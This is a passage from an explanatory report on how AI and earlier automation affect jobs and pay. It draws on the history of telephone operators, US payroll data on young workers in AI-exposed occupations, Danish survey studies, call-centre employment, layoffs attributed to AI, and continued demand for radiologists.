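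Practice on old cases could replace some of the lost experience. Catalini and colleagues expect AI-driven simulations to shorten the time it takes to master a skill, and classification suits this well because employers have large stores of cases with known answers. A trainee injury coder could code a thousand past reports and compare each answer with the experts'. But someone has to pay the trainee's wages, and practice on old reports earns the employer nothing. A competitor may also hire the trainee afterwards. An employer that stops training saves money immediately, while the resulting shortage of experts appears only years later and affects its competitors as well.

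## What has happened to employment and pay

Language models are too new for anyone to know how a claims clerk's career turns out after an employer automates the sorting. But census records show what happened to telephone operators after machines took over their main task about a century ago.

### What became of the telephone operators

In 1920 almost every telephone call in the United States needed an operator, usually a young woman, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect two subscribers. The work got harder as the network grew, because an exchange with 10,000 subscribers had almost 50 million possible pairs of callers. So AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began installing mechanical switches, which let callers dial numbers themselves. By 1940 the switches served more than half of the network. Smaller cities typically changed over all at once.

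Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found the dates of these changeovers in AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed over by 1940. After a changeover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

Feigenbaum and Gross tracked women already working as operators to the next census, ten years later, using family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to find those who had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that automated with women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood type elsewhere, including operators in cities that still connected calls by hand. Operators in the automated cities were less likely to have any job ten years later, and those who did work were more likely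 to be in a lower-paying occupation. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while older operators in particular tended to stop working. The average loss was limited because many operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, but the women who had hoped to make a career of it lost a lot.

Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. Operator jobs had made up about 2 percent of employment in their age group and, because turnover was high, might have been the first job for 10 to 15 percent of young women. Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall. More of them became secretaries and typists, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants for less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that pay fell across these local labour markets, though wage data for the period are limited.

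Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that businesses found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. This happened less in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when few businesses were expanding. The new jobs did not come from cheaper telephone calls, since mechanical switching raised productivity only a little.

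The comparison with AI is encouraging for future workers only if other jobs are available to them. In an earlier version of their paper, revised in 2022, Feigenbaum and Gross note that cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives each made up about 2 percent of US employment in 2017, roughly the share of working women who were operators in 1920. Mechanical switching affected one such occupation, but AI can do parts of the work of clerks and customer service representatives at the same time, and also of secretaries, an occupation that absorbed many of the would-be operators.

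### The long decline of clerical work

Routine office jobs were disappearing long before ChatGPT. The number of US accounting clerks fell by about a third between 1980 and 2018, or roughly 1 percent a year. Any fall in clerical employment since 2022 therefore has to be compared with the fall expected from the earlier trend.

The US government expects some of these occupations to shrink faster over the next decade. The table uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*.

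| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | 26,500 | −34.4 |
| Telephone operators | 3,500 | 2,500 | −27.6 |
| Switchboard operators | 35,400 | 26,200 | −26.0 |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5 |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5 |

The projected decline for data entry keyers works out to almost 3 percent a year. Larger occupations are projected to shrink more slowly but lose more jobs. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects 141,800 fewer customer service representatives by 2035, a drop of 5 percent and more than four times the loss among keyers. Office and administrative support, the group that includes insurance claims clerks, is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent, the largest loss of any major group. In its previous projections, the Bureau expected medical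 records jobs to grow.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes part of the clerical decline to AI. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, it expected AI to limit demand for legal secretaries, customer service representatives and the clerks who check credit applications. According to a Bureau presentation on its methods, staff use exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, then adjust the projections "conservatively". None of the projected losses has happened yet.

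### What US payroll records show

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into five equal groups by β, the exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues, and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

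Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement. Employment rose by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths, it rose by about 10 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, the pattern is very different. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The two exposed groups had 57 percent of this age group's jobs in November 2022, so the change for every 1,000 young workers looks like this:

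| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if all had grown by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The exposed occupations have 507 young workers, 19 percent fewer than the 627 they would have had if they had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 percent with data up to July 2025.

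The 19 percent figure overstates the number of jobs lost. Young people's total employment fell by only about 2 percent, because growth elsewhere made up for most of the decline. Workers who move from more exposed to less exposed occupations also count twice, since they lower one group's employment and raise the other's. If 60 of the 570 had moved this way, the shortfall would be 21 percent with no loss of employment. The measure is still good evidence that young people's prospects in exposed occupations have worsened compared with those elsewhere.

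The most exposed fifth includes many occupations that involve classification, such as insurance claims clerks, billing clerks, medical records technicians and paralegals. It also includes software developers and chief executives, so the result doesn't measure classification work alone. The gap also exists outside the technology industry. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it, and leaving out technology firms makes it slightly smaller.

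### Fewer hires rather than more dismissals

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is falling by 3.8 percent a year. A 10 percent cut in hiring could produce a decline of about that size. For example, if 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 work in an occupation and 400 of them leave or turn 26 each year, employers need to hire 400 replacements to keep the number the same. If they hire 360, the number falls by 4 percent in a year.

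Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in payroll records that, since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, while a gap has opened in hiring rates. Human resources executives quoted in a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, likewise describe AI's effect mostly as avoided hiring. Dismissals may still play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

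One would expect hiring to slow if models handle the easy cases that beginners used to learn on. The link between automating uses of AI and weaker employment is also strongest for the youngest workers. For each additional standard deviation of automating use, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30. Among workers over 40, automating use had almost no relationship with employment growth, and assisting use was associated with slightly faster growth.

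Customer service follows the same age pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (last updated 21 October 2026) shows that employment of customer service representatives is noticeably lower than in 2022 for people under 31 and higher for every older group. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, who have little exposure to AI. Young home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, have gained more jobs than older ones.

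Young women have fared worse than young men. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment has fallen since ChatGPT's release by 4.5 percent a year for women and 2.5 percent for men. Women also did worse in the least exposed fifth, where their employment grew by 1.3 percent a year and men's by 2.7 percent. Most of the AI-related difference therefore comes from more women working in exposed occupations.

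The decline continued into the summer of 2026. In June, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 4.3 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP. In her next update, Richardson reported a 3 percent annual decline for July, the 34th month in a row with a decline. One slightly better month is too little to show that the decline is slowing.

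### Why pay has hardly moved

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI at any age, although lower demand for beginners might be expected to reduce their pay. They looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires, because average pay can mislead when hiring falls and longer-serving, better-paid staff make up more of the group. Real base pay for those who stayed grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young new hires grew at a similar rate whether or not their occupation was exposed. Both differences were very small compared with the gap in employment.

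One possible reason is that firms rarely cut salaries and prefer to hire fewer people. Another is that AI removes easy tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others, so gains and losses in pay cancel out in the average, as Autor and Thompson's account of clerks suggests. The records also leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, so some pay cuts may not appear in them, such as when a customer service representative loses a bonus because a chatbot now takes the easy calls.

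### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not an estimate of what AI caused. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 would also widen the gap. To test some alternative explanations, they compared occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The data come from a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018.

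| Comparing occupations that are similar in | Gap by June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all occupations) | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8 |

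Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Adjusting for education halves it. After adjusting for all three, the data are compatible with anything from a 19-point gap to a small advantage for exposed occupations.

Recent graduates may have weaker skills because the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, or the market for graduates may have worsened for some other reason. In either case, the smaller gap, which adjusts for education, is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so jobs that need a degree may be losing young workers because AI can do them. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. Education can't explain the whole decline, because exposed jobs also lost young workers in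 occupations where fewer than 30 percent of staff have degrees. Many clerical jobs are in this group.

Differences that began before ChatGPT are another problem. During the pandemic, young people's employment grew faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, by about 13 points up to mid-2020, and then fell back. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the two groups were roughly where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The most exposed occupations then fell behind by about another 17 points over more than three years. The end of the pandemic boom therefore explains the decline before ChatGPT better than the one after it.

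The timing of the decline also gives reason for caution. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, compares exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm, which removes anything that affected the whole firm. On this comparison the decline became significant only in 2024, so other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier drop. The later date is also more plausible, since few employers could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within weeks of its release. But in the August revision of their main paper, the within-firm results changed noticeably when the researchers improved their data, and they now rely on the simpler comparison.

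The pattern is also weaker in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2 points and may have been zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll sample. ADP's sample contains few small firms, and because it follows a fixed set of firms, it misses young people who found work at new firms. Changes in how the government weights its survey may also explain some of the difference.

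In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. The payroll result is therefore more credible for trainees at insurers or law firms than for those at hospitals or government agencies.

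### Studies that find little or no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish workers' survey answers to government records of their earnings and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks and customer support specialists. They compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and non-users. For example, if both groups' earnings rose by 6 percent after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effect would be zero.

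Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates of the average effects of chatbots were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out effects above 2 percent up to December 2024. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among daily users or people who reported saving a lot of time. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no unusual changes in employment, hiring or departures, even among young workers.

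Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office jobs. Earnings grew 12 points faster for those who moved than for other workers, but too few people moved to raise the average. Some of them may have been ambitious people who would have moved anyway.

Gimbel and her colleagues at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, examined the US *occupational mix*, the share of workers in each occupation. They explained in an article for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable jobs should fall. They found that the labour market was largely stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An updated Budget Lab report from early 2026, quoted in Fortune (2026), again describes "stability, not major disruption" in the economy as a whole. According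 to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026) then allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and still found no link between exposure to AI and total employment.

These American findings are largely consistent with the payroll study, which also finds no large effect on total employment. In 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4 percent of the jobs in the payroll sample, and 57 percent of those jobs, or about 4 percent of the whole sample, were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Even the full 19 percent shortfall among these young workers amounts to less than 1 percent of the sample's employment, which could easily be missed in the total. The survey behind the Budget Lab's work also includes too few young people in each occupation to measure them well.

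The disagreement with the Danish study is more serious. Humlum and Vestergaard also find that young people's employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, but by about as much at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at those that did not. If AI caused the decline, it would probably be larger where employers had adopted AI.

AI could also affect employers that don't use it. An insurer without AI may stop hiring clerks because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or because it sends its claims to a contractor that uses AI. Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't would then understate the effect of AI on hiring. Comparing occupations would capture these indirect effects, but it would also capture unrelated changes in those occupations, a problem that comparing employers avoids.

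The Danish study is also a poor test of automated classification. It surveyed workers about chatbots, not about models that employers connect directly to their own software. Clerks whose work such a model takes over might never use a chatbot, and people who would have done that work might never have been hired. The data end in December 2024, only about a year after the American decline became clear in the within-firm comparison, and models have improved a great deal since.

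Findings from other studies are mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, cited in the Stanford lab's summary, found that junior employment in the US fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. They identified adopters from job advertisements that asked for AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard consider such advertisements an uncertain guide to whether staff use the tools. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed sectors up to 2024. According to a Brookings review, the evidence is inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

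That judgement seems right about the cause but too dismissive of the pattern. Researchers have found weaker employment or hiring for young people in jobs exposed to AI, using American payroll records, government data and data from Denmark. The drop in job starts that Massenkoff and McCrory found among people under 26 is weaker evidence of the same pattern. AI could plausibly have caused anything from a small part of the pattern to most of it.

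### Call centres

Call centres offer a more direct test than broad groups of occupations, because companies have tried hard to replace call centre staff with chatbots. Revelio Labs (October 2026), a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The US government projects a fall of about that size for customer service representatives, but over ten years rather than under three.

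The decline began in rich countries, around the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The telephone operators who kept working also tended to end up in lower-paid occupations.

The Philippines, one of the world's main locations for call centres, seems to be an exception. Contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). The association has an interest in presenting the industry as healthy, and its figure includes back-office firms that do work such as processing claims.

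Both figures can be right. Suppose a bank closes a call centre with 100 staff in Ohio, gives the simple enquiries to a chatbot and hires 60 people in Manila for the rest. Call centre employment falls by 40 worldwide but rises by 60 in the Philippines. AI can also speed up such a move if it helps staff abroad answer questions that used to need local knowledge. Growth in the Philippines is therefore weak evidence that chatbots don't replace call centre workers, and that growth might end once chatbots can handle the harder calls too.

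### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies named AI as the reason for 208,000 layoffs in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, out of well over a million people whom American employers lay off or dismiss in a normal month.

The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing". Investors are likely to prefer a company that is adopting new technology to one that hired too many people or is losing customers. TikTok's London moderators are in a legal dispute over a similar question about the reasons for job cuts.

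The count could also be too low, because companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff or attracting politicians' attention. Fortune reports that when Amazon made large job cuts while investing heavily in AI, it said it was reducing bureaucracy. Nobody outside a company can check whether its stated reason is the real one, and managers may not know themselves if a reorganisation had several causes.

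An even larger problem is that layoffs are probably the wrong thing to count. If employers respond to AI mostly by hiring fewer beginners, nobody loses a job and no announcement appears. A contractor that loses a labelling contract may not name AI as the reason either. The number of layoffs attributed to AI could greatly understate or overstate its effect on employment.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. This is larger than the layoff count, but few laid-off customer service workers will become electricians. The difference between the two figures is also not AI's net effect on jobs, because neither includes hiring that AI prevented.

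### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they could. *The algorithm will see you now* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American residency programmes, which train new specialists, instead offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so radiologists' pay rose by roughly a tenth after inflation.

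Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If software halved that time, the labour per scan would fall by 18 percent, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if scans rose by 22 percent (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). Data entry keyers spend nearly the whole day on the task that software takes over. Halving that time would cut the labour per record almost in half, so keeping every keyer employed would take nearly twice as many records, which few employers have.

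Beginners are also better protected in radiology than in law firms, which rely on trainees' simple work to pay for training them. In American hospitals, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, pays much of the cost of training doctors, so the number of training places depends less on whether a beginner's work is worth more than a machine's.

Growth in demand might no longer make up for the work AI saves if readings of other kinds of scan fell as much as in the Swedish breast screening trial, where radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Hospitals with unfilled vacancies could absorb the reduction in work for some years without dismissing anyone, so a fall in the need for radiologists would probably appear first as fewer vacancies.
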